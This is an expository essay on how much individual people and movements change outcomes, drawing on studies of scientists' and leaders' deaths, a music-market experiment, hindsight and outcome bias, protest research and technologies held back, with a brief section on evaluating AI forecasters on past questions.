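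The replacement rate depends partly on the actor's own effect on the field. A field may seem to have no successor to its leading expert because the expert's presence has persuaded capable people to work on something else. A forecaster who counts only current rivals would then underestimate how quickly others would step in.

These results most clearly support the claim that an eminent scientist can affect the direction of a field while having little effect on how much everyone else publishes. They don't show that a field is better off when its leading scientist dies. The counts leave out the scientist's own papers, both before and after the death, so they miss the work the scientist would have gone on to do. The newcomers' papers also did not radically disrupt their subfields.

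### National leaders

How much one person matters may also depend on how much power their position gives them. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested this with national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 1,108 leaders, 105 died in office, not counting those killed in coups. They excluded 28 assassinations, because a failing economy might provoke one. For 57 of the remaining deaths, all from illness or accident, they could compare economic growth in the five years before and after.

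The average change in growth was almost exactly zero. This doesn't mean that leaders are unimportant, because growth should rise after the death of a bad leader and fall after the death of a good one. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual, in either direction. The variance of the changes was 1.31 times what normal fluctuations would produce. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, the leader's effect follows from the excess:

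effect of one standard deviation in leader quality = s × √((J − 1)/T)

Here s is the usual variation in yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, J is the variance ratio of 1.31, and T is the five years on each side of the death. The result is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than under an average leader.

The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, and strongest for those without political parties or a legislature to restrain them. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders. A democratic leader's policies may still matter a lot, because the method detects only differences between a leader and the successor. If a colleague from the same party takes over and continues the same policies,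 growth will not change. This is the right comparison for judging counterfactual impact, since a leader whose successor would do the same things is replaceable.

Even if leaders matter in general, it is very hard to tell which ones mattered. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of each of 650 leaders who held office for at least three years. Only about 45 of them, or 7%, had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

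The main problem is that growth varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to the leader. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings used a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for leaders, 1 point for lasting differences between countries, and 5 points for yearly luck. Averaging over three years reduces the variance due to luck from 25 to 25/3, or 8.3. The leader's share of the variance in average growth is then

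1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 8.3) ≈ 0.19

If a country grows 6 percentage points faster than expected for three years, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is therefore 0.19 × 6, or about 1.2 points. The 95% range runs from about −1.5 to 3.9, so even a leader who presided over a boom that large may have contributed nothing. The full method also uses growth under the country's other leaders. Using a leader's average growth rate as the estimate of their effect was less accurate than assuming that no leader had any effect.

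Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45. Easterly and Pennings agree that autocrats vary more in quality, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, which makes each autocrat's contribution harder to detect. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is widely admired, had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras, now largely forgotten, had the most significant negative effect, after his overthrow of Haiti's elected president led to crippling foreign sanctions.

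Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, cast doubt on the idea that some autocrats raise economic growth. In data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, autocrats with unusually high growth were no more common than chance would predict, while those with unusually low growth were more common. Growth under the high-growth autocrats was also no higher than it had been just before they took power. This is fairly strong evidence, because Rizio and Skali had selected these autocrats for high growth, which should have made an improvement easy to find. Their finding that growth fell after bad autocrats took power is less persuasive, because they had selected that group for low growth, which should have made a decline easy to find.

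A forecaster can reasonably expect people with unchecked power to have larger effects than people whose institutions restrain them. But a good record in office is weak evidence that the leader caused the success. The same is true of a chief executive who takes over a company that was already growing fast.

### Scientific communities cut off from each other

War and politics sometimes separate communities of researchers. If discoveries were inevitable, each side should still make much the same ones. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the First World War, which divided scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, often by more than a year according to Clancy, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After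 the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues.

The share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it. Paper titles from the two camps also became less similar, by half a standard deviation. Clancy notes that they drew further apart each year of the war. The divergence stopped afterward, but the two camps did not fully converge.

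Scientists also did not simply make the missing discoveries themselves. Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had relied on foreign work, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had not. Scientists who had relied on the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were at least twice as large for those who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. These losses suggest that the best foreign work was hard to replace.

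The war could have caused some of this in other ways, for example by drawing chemists into weapons research. But the results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, and when they compared only scientists in the same field and camp. The difference in paper titles is weaker evidence against inevitability. It shows that the two sides worked on different topics for some years, but each side might still have made the other's discoveries later.

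The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Harvard's *After the Cold War* reports that Soviet and Western mathematicians seldom collaborated or exchanged ideas before the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy recounts examples from Borjas and Doran of what each side missed. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school around his work on probability. The young Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem there and opened a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

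After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that total output grew greatly. If the number of university posts and journal pages was roughly fixed, the newcomers would largely have taken places that would have gone to Americans.

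The same period provides evidence for both sides of the argument about replaceability. When mathematicians competed for the same posts, one's papers readily replaced another's, but the ideas of Kolmogorov's school had no full American equivalent for decades. Clancy notes that the low rates of duplicate discovery in ordinary research, if taken literally, imply that an isolated America would not have known most Soviet results. He doubts the gap was that large, because the new ideas did not transform American mathematics when they arrived. The isolation was also never complete.

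### Vital to an organisation, replaceable in a field

A person can be essential to an organisation and still make little difference to the field. A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If a company loses some of its sales without its founder and rivals pick up part of the loss, the effect on the whole market is

market loss = company's market share × share of its sales lost × share that rivals do not replace

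Suppose a company has half the market and would lose 60% of its sales without its founder. If rivals would replace 90% of those lost sales, the market shrinks by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. If they would replace only 20%, it shrinks by 24%. The company loses the same amount in both cases, so we can't tell which case applies from evidence about the company alone. Even in the first case, rivals gain 27% of the original market, which could matter a great deal if the founder would have used that control differently.

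The death studies also cover only people who had already started something, and they measure only what those people would have contributed after the time of their death. The scientists' median age at death was 61, and the national leaders who died were on average eight years older than the typical leader in office. Albert Einstein turned 61 in 1940, about 25 years after he completed general relativity. If he had died then, a study of the following years could not have shown how much later the theory would have been developed without him.

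Founders present the same difficulty. Becker and Hvide give the example of a restaurant owner who chooses the location, the menu and the staff. If the restaurant does as well after the owner dies, those first choices may still have been the reason for its success. If someone dies before opening a restaurant, the data include no firm to follow, so we cannot learn from these studies whether someone else would have founded a similar one.

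The results may not carry over to technologies that only a few large organisations can develop. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where research is so expensive that a few large teams do most of it. Many capable outsiders could enter a life-science subfield after its leading figure died, but newcomers might take much longer to arrive in a field where entry costs billions of dollars, even if many people had the necessary knowledge.

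## Experiments on chance success and on judging it afterwards

Studies of founders' deaths can't show whether a company would have succeeded if its first months had gone slightly differently. To learn that, we would have to rerun history. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. A fan can always say it succeeded because it had what readers wanted, and we could settle the argument only by returning to the day of publication several times and seeing whether the book became a hit each time.

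Nobody can do that with a real book, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something close to it with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

### A music market with eight histories

They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. In two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. In each experiment, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors to a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any differences between the worlds came from chance and from how people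 responded to one another's choices.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order, and visitors who saw the download counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. The second experiment put the most downloaded songs at the top of a single column, and those chances became almost 50% and 5%. Some of that change may be due to position on the page, because people tend to click on whatever comes first.

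Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes:

G = average difference in market share between two songs / (2 × average market share)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. With 48 songs, the average market share is about 2.1%. In the second experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 in the independent group, so the market shares of two songs picked at random differed by about 0.8 percentage points on average. In the eight worlds it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, an average difference of 1.9 to 2.3 points. In the first experiment, which had no sorted list, the worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, so every world with a sorted list was more unequal than every world without one.

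Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's market share in every pair of worlds. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody influenced anybody, so the researchers also split the independent group randomly in half a thousand times and compared the halves. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the differences between worlds by about another 50%, although Salganik and Watts acknowledge that the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

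### What quality still predicted

A song's popularity in the independent group is a reasonable measure of its quality, or at least of its appeal to these listeners. The best songs by this measure never did very badly in the eight worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most, so it was easier to pick out failures than hits.

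Quality strongly affected the average result. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds, the averages from the first two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Anyone who could observe all eight worlds would therefore have a good idea of which songs people liked, but in a real market people can observe only one outcome.

People's reactions after listening were more stable than the download totals. In the second experiment, 40% of listens in the eight worlds led to a download, compared with 38% in the independent group. The download counts seem to have affected which songs people tried much more than whether they liked them. According to MIT News, researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory later reanalysed the data and found a clear quantitative indicator of quality. A forecaster comparing two young technologies might learn more from how many people keep using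 each one after trying it than from how many have tried it.

A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, produced about as much inequality as the second. It also seems to have produced less unpredictability, which Salganik and Watts attribute to these participants listening much more. In the worlds with download counts, they tried an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. Tastes differed too. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

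### From songs to technologies

People often choose technologies that others have already chosen, as they do with songs. In some ways this influence is probably stronger for technologies than it was in the experiment. Even for music, Salganik and colleagues expected it to be far stronger in the real market, which has marketing and media attention, than on their website. Visitors to the site could download as many songs as they liked, whereas a company usually settles on one operating system or supplier and then has reasons to stay with it. An early lead in technology also brings in money that can pay for a better product, whereas the leading song in the experiment did not improve.

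Other differences make technologies more predictable than songs. A buyer can test whether one battery lasts longer than another, and a large customer will spend months on such tests, while half of the visitors to the experiment's music site listened to no more than one song. The experiment also left out the weakest competitors. Salganik and colleagues drew their songs from bands that paid for a premium page on a music website, because many of the other bands' recordings were very poor. Luck therefore probably mattered more than it would have if weaker bands had been included, as it did among the Wisconsin school superintendents. A market that includes products that don't work should be easier to predict.

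The experiment is good evidence that a very large success can depend on early chance, as Denrell and Liu's argument about self-reinforcing markets requires. But it does not give a figure for luck's share of success that we can apply to software or rockets. It also provides little evidence about inventors, because all 48 songs existed in every world, and if one hit had been missing, its listeners would have had 47 other songs to choose from.

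### Hindsight bias

In any one world, the winning songs could easily have looked like obvious winners. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the more predictable success appears in retrospect. Psychologists have studied this illusion since the 1970s, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments.

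Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It described brave defenders, difficult mountains and British officers who learned caution only after sharp reverses. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that stated how the war had ended, and each got a different ending. All of them then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage. In one version there were 20 people in each group:

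| Outcome | Estimate by people told no ending | Estimate by people told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had been told a false ending. Each group still thought the passage pointed towards the ending it had been told, and the figures in the last column add up to 171%.

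Fischhoff repeated this experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Knowing the outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points (range 3.6 to 23.4), and roughly doubled its estimated odds. It also changed which facts seemed relevant. People who believed the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

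Raising the estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because an outcome can teach us something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore told new groups an ending and asked them to respond as they would have if they had not known it, so that their answers could be checked against those of people who really hadn't known. Being told to ignore the ending made little difference. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher, and when he asked them to guess how other, uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points.

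People's memories of their own estimates change in the same direction. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and as lower for events they believed had not.

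Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. A 2021 study by Chen and others, with 890 participants, reproduced the result of the experiment in which people had to ignore what they knew. The other two attempts failed, and one of them, by Seda and others in 2025, concluded that Fischhoff's original experiment has low replicability. Studies using other methods, including the Nixon study, support the direction of the effect. But the original groups were small, so it would be a mistake to subtract a standard 10.8 points from every judgment about the past.

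### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. It is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, which changes how likely the outcome seems to have been, but someone can have either without the other. Outcome bias can occur even when everyone knows the exact odds, as when people call a gambler clever for winning at roulette.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated the quality of a decision from its outcome by stating the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation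 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the medical cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked afterwards said that they should not take the outcome into account, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

The same thing happened with simple gambles, where the decision-maker could not have had private information. In one case, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A business equivalent would be admiring a company for staying out of a market because its rivals later failed there.

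In another experiment, participants also rated how competent the physician would be in the future. Success raised that rating in five of six pairs of cases, but only by about 3 points out of 100 on average. People may therefore be more careful when judging a person than when judging a single decision.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people and found a much larger effect. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. At a d of 1, the average person who read about a success rates the decision higher than about 84% of those who read about a failure. The effect was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count, but there were so few of them that it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

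The most likely reason for the difference is that Baron and Hershey's students saw every case with both endings, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Participants in the newer study saw only one ending, as observers of real decisions do.

An outcome can still be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey note that if the decision-maker knew things we don't, a good result suggests those things were favourable. Founders usually know far more about their product than outsiders do, so it would be wrong to ignore how their decisions turned out. But it is a mistake to keep counting the result after we have learned what they knew.

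### Founders who misremember their chances

Most of this evidence comes from people judging events that did not affect them. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, studied people who were trying to start a business. Their data came from a US survey that found such people by telephone and interviewed them again in later years. In the first interview, founders estimated the chance that their business would be operating in five years. Interviewers later asked those who had given up what the probability of it becoming an operating business had been when they first got involved.

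| 198 founders who gave up | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance stated while they were still trying | 77.3% | 80% |
| Chance recalled after giving up | 58.8% | 50% |

These were mostly serious attempts, since 92% of the founders had put in their own money. Founders with a postgraduate education showed less of a shift. Age, experience of running a business and the time between the interviews (at least 11 months) made no detectable difference.

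Hindsight bias is a plausible explanation for the 18.5-point drop, but the timing of the first interview may also have contributed. The founders were already at work by then, and if their confidence had grown since the beginning, some may have correctly remembered starting out with less. The wording of the two questions also differed, but this should have made the recalled figure higher, because the first question asked about being in business five years later, which is harder than getting started at all.

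Also, only people who had given up were asked the second question. If successful founders had recalled lower chances too, something other than knowing that the business had failed would have to be the cause. A median of exactly 50% suggests that some people may have been unsure what to answer. The two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.15, so a founder's recollection was almost useless for estimating their original answer.

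If the bias is real, it does practical harm. Goodwin points out that hindsight bias makes it harder for forecasters to learn from their past errors, and these founders had made a large one. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. For a business that failed, a forecast of 77.3% scores 0.60 and one of 58.8% scores 0.35. Misremembering the first as the second would make the typical founder's error look about 40% smaller. About 86% of the founders thought their next startup would have a better chance than the last one, and fewer than 2% thought its chance would be worse.

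### One founder's story, with and without its ending

Both biases can distort an estimate of how much one person matters, sometimes in opposite directions. Imagine a founder who leaves a university post to develop a new battery, ignores experts who doubt the chemistry, and turns down $50 million for the company. Suppose one in five such founders is exceptionally able, and that able founders succeed 20% of the time and the others 5%.

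Before we hear the ending, the chance that this founder is exceptionally able is 20%, and the chance of success is 8%. If the company succeeds, the chance that the founder is exceptionally able rises to 50%:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.5

If it fails, the chance falls to about 17%. So the ending should change our opinion, and success should change it considerably.

Hindsight bias raises the estimate of the founder's ability further. Someone who knows that the company succeeded may start to feel that an able person with this plan had perhaps a 60% chance of success instead of 20%. The same calculation then gives a 75% chance that the founder is exceptionally able. The experts' doubts, which seemed like a serious warning before, now look like the usual resistance to new ideas.

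Outcome bias affects how people judge the refusal of the $50 million. If success would make the company worth $1 billion and failure would make it worthless, an 8% chance of success is worth $80 million on average, so refusing was a defensible gamble even if the company later failed. But people tend to call the refusal arrogant if they know the company failed and visionary if they know it succeeded.

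Hindsight can also make the founder seem less important. Suppose a rival originally had a 30% chance of producing the same battery within five years. Once the battery is in wide use, its arrival may seem inevitable. If knowing the outcome doubles the estimated odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's experiments, the estimate rises to 46%, and the founder looks easier to replace. The same story can therefore make someone inclined to agree with Carlyle surer that the founder was a genius, and someone inclined to agree with Gilfillan surer that anybody could have done it.

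These distortions add to survivorship bias, because we are much more likely to hear this founder's story at all if the company succeeded.

### Remedies

The most dependable remedy for faulty memory is to write down a probability before the outcome is known. Cassar and Craig, like the researchers who studied Nixon's trips, could detect misremembering only because they had written estimates to check against. For a question about one actor's impact, it is also worth recording who the rivals are and how soon each might succeed, because hindsight will later make this seem obvious. A written record exposes errors in the original estimate but doesn't prevent them. The founders' 77% was far too optimistic for a group that all gave up.

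When judging past events, it helps to work out how they could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude from a research review that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. For the telephone, one might describe in detail how Gray files a full application the next day and his backer pays for a legal fight. The story has to be specific, since telling people to disregard the outcome hardly worked in Fischhoff's experiments. Cassar and Craig also cite a study which found that the bias tends to persist even after clear warnings. Roese and Vohs add that new tools for visualising data may make it worse. This seems plausible for the smooth curves that often illustrate the rise of a technology, because they leave out the points where it might have stalled.

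Outcome bias needs a different remedy, because the person judging may already have estimated the probabilities correctly. The surest method is to have someone who doesn't know the result assess the decision from documents written at the time. If that is impossible, rating the decision twice, once for each possible outcome, may help. The bias was smaller among students who saw both outcomes than among people who saw only one, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

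### Testing AI forecasters on past questions

Researchers meet a similar problem when they test AI systems as forecasters. Questions about the past are convenient because the answers are already available. But if a language model's training text includes reports of what happened, the model may be recalling the answer instead of predicting it. Telling the model to answer as if it were still 2023 is then no more reliable than Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the ending. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that knowledge of outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways.

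Using only questions about events after the model's training data ends removes the most obvious way for answers to leak. Answers can still leak if the model can search the web, since a page with an early date may contain later corrections. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Someone writing questions today about the startups of 2023 will think first of the ones that became famous, so a startup's appearance in a question is a hint that it did well. Hiding the founders' names, as VCBench did, doesn't correct for how the cases were chosen.

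Leaked answers can make a forecasting model look better than it is. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right without any leaks. If the answers to 20 of them have leaked, it will on average get those 20 right plus 60% of the other 80, for a total of 68. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the extra eight came from better judgment.

The cleanest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet, store the answers and wait, which also works for people. But the forecasts that matter most here are the hardest to test because they take so long to resolve. A question about next month's share prices resolves in weeks, while it may take decades to see whether a particular company has changed a whole economy.

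## How often movements change the course of a technology

Movements can shape a technology too, usually by trying to slow it or restrict its use. They are harder to count than startups because nobody keeps a register of them. The best-known count concerns governments rather than technologies. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

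Nearly all of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. A campaign needed recognisable leaders and tactics that continued over time, which excluded riots and spontaneous protests. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. They counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures. Requiring a discernible effect brings the count closer to measuring counterfactual impact, but they had to judge that effect knowing how each campaign had ended, which leaves room for hindsight bias.

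The list probably omits many failed campaigns. Its violent campaigns come mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and its nonviolent ones from writing about nonviolent movements and from experts' suggestions. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they could not include peaceful movements that governments crushed very early. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later named 13 missing campaigns in South America, though he may have used different criteria. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

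Closing the gap would take many missing failures, however. If 53 of 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns succeeded and another 50 failed without leaving a record, the true rate is 53/150, or 35%. Bringing it down to 26% would take about 104 unrecorded failures, more than the number of recorded campaigns. Small violent uprisings are also missing from the record, and most of those presumably failed too.

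It is less certain that nonviolence itself explains the gap. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which control for other influences such as country size and level of democracy. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect. In the fullest of the other five, which covers 134 campaigns, adding one simulated nonviolent failure was on average enough to make the effect insignificant. The original estimate was significant only at the lenient 10% level, so a small change could make it insignificant. The model also controls for the number of participants, which removes part of the effect if nonviolence works by attracting more people. Without that control, the result withstood more added failures, but other factors that the model leaves out could still explain it. Dworschak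 concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and does not claim that violence works better.

### The 3.5% rule

The same research produced a popular rule of thumb that no government has survived a challenge in which 3.5% of its population took part at the peak. In a country of 60 million, 3.5% is 2.1 million people. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) describes it as a tendency rather than a law. A movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population had joined. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the threshold isn't necessary for success either. The pattern also doesn't show that high participation alone makes movements succeed, since many people join only once a movement seems likely to win.

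These rates are a poor guide to movements that try to change a technology. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth warns that findings about regime change and self-determination may not apply to other kinds of reform. The data set leaves out closer comparisons, such as the US civil rights movement and other major social and economic campaigns. A campaign against a government also faces one opponent in one country, whereas several countries may be able to develop the same technology. If a movement had to win in five countries, with an independent 53% chance in each, it would have about a 4% chance of winning in all five. The true figure could be higher, because a victory in one country can encourage people elsewhere, but we can't estimate how much higher from the count of campaigns.

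### What rain reveals about protest

Counting successes cannot show whether protest causes change, because people protest more where a cause is already popular. Rain helps to separate the two. An unexpectedly wet day keeps some protesters at home for reasons unrelated to local opinion, so researchers can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry:

effect per protester = votes lost because of rain / protesters lost because of rain

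If rain keeps 100 people in a county away from a rally and the cause later gets 1,200 fewer votes there, the estimate is 12 votes per protester. This assumes that the rain affected later votes only through the rally.

Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain that day lowered the Republican vote in a later election by about one percentage point, and each additional protester corresponded to roughly 13 more Republican votes. The Democratic vote did not rise where it had rained, so the rallies probably mobilised supporters more than they changed minds. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for 627 other dates, and almost none showed an effect as large.

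Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found a longer-lasting effect from the first Earth Day, a day of environmental demonstrations on 22 April 1970. In places where it rained that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and birth defects were more common in the 1980s. Rain on other days had no such effect. The evidence about pollution is weaker, since only one of the five pollutants they examined, carbon monoxide, changed clearly.

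The method doesn't always work. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) applied it to the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, but rain also seemed to affect the vote in six of nine comparison periods, including one about a month before the protests began. Wet weather may have persisted in the same places, or those places may have differed in some other way. Rain did not predict attendance at the 2017 Women's March, so Larreboure and González (2021) used a combination of weather measures that an algorithm selected, which makes their result harder to check. Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s backfired.

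Together, these studies make it likely that peaceful protest can shift votes in the United States. But they compare larger and smaller local protests within movements that were already national, so they cannot show what would have happened without the movement. Votes also affect a technology only indirectly. A one-percentage-point shift matters only if the election is close and the candidates would treat the technology differently.

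### Technologies that people held back

More direct evidence comes from technologies that societies could have used more than they did. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises several cases, including nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to reduce global warming). Genetically modified crops, which met resistance in Europe, are another example.

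| Technology | What slowed | Where and when | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Construction of plants | United States from about 1970; a ban in Italy; a phase-out in Germany from 2011 to 2023 | Regulation and public opposition, which raised costs; accidents |
| Genetically modified crops | Approval and planting | Europe from the late 1990s, with little planting even in 2018 | A movement, national bans and supermarkets, after a food scare |
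| Geoengineering | Published research, then outdoor experiments | Internationally; papers until about 2006, experiments much longer | Scientists' disapproval and small advocacy groups |

In nuclear power, the causes reinforced one another. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper to build as engineers gained experience. Costs then began to rise, and Korzekwa estimates that American safety oversight eventually increased them tenfold. The accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) came too late to have started the rise, but opponents have cited such disasters ever since. Costs rose much less steeply in France, which kept building plants.

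Even temporary opposition can have a lasting effect on cost. Suppose a technology becomes 20% cheaper each time the total amount built doubles. After three doublings, it costs 0.8³, or 51%, of the original price. If opposition prevents the last two doublings, the technology still costs 80% of the original price, 56% more than it would have. A later forecaster could easily blame the slowdown on the high price, even though the price was partly a result of the slowdown.

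Geoengineering research shows how much influence a small group can have at an early stage. Climate scientists long treated the subject as almost taboo, and organisers cancelled two planned outdoor experiments, SPICE and SCoPEx. Opponents argued that nobody had shown the experiments to be safe, but showing this would have required research. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a much-cited paper on geoengineering, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. One prestigious scientist thus seems to have helped undo a whole community's restraint, though growing worry about the climate might soon have had the same result.

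People sometimes hold back a technology without a protest movement. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics committees and medical norms were enough to prevent earlier trials.

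These cases can't show how often movements succeed, because researchers chose them as examples of restraint. That creates survivorship bias, since movements that failed are left out. Nobody has compiled a full list of the technologies that movements have seriously opposed, and a fair one would be hard to make. People forget many failed protests, which makes movements look more successful than they were. They also forget some successes, because a technology that its developers abandoned early can later seem never to have been viable.

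People in these cases may also have resisted less temptation than it seems. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but no company could collect most of that money. Similarly, much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Modified crops are a better test in this respect, because their makers had a great deal to lose.

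### The European campaign against modified crops

Scientists had produced the first genetically modified plant by 1982. Environmental groups in Europe began to question the technology in the 1980s, but most people had not heard of it. There was almost no regulation before 1990. World sales of modified seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, one of the largest producers, was worth more than $25 billion in the late 1990s.

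Genetically modified crops reached Europe in 1996, in the middle of the crisis over mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that people could catch from infected beef. News of Dolly the cloned sheep broke the following February. Both made people more suspicious of what scientists and officials were doing with animals and food, though neither had anything to do with modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

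Activists took advantage of this moment with protests that were mostly small but attracted a lot of attention. In one, people dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices. From 1997, several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. By the spring of 1999, campaigns had persuaded the major supermarket chains to remove modified ingredients from their products. That June, five governments refused to approve any new modified crops, which began an unofficial moratorium that lasted several years.

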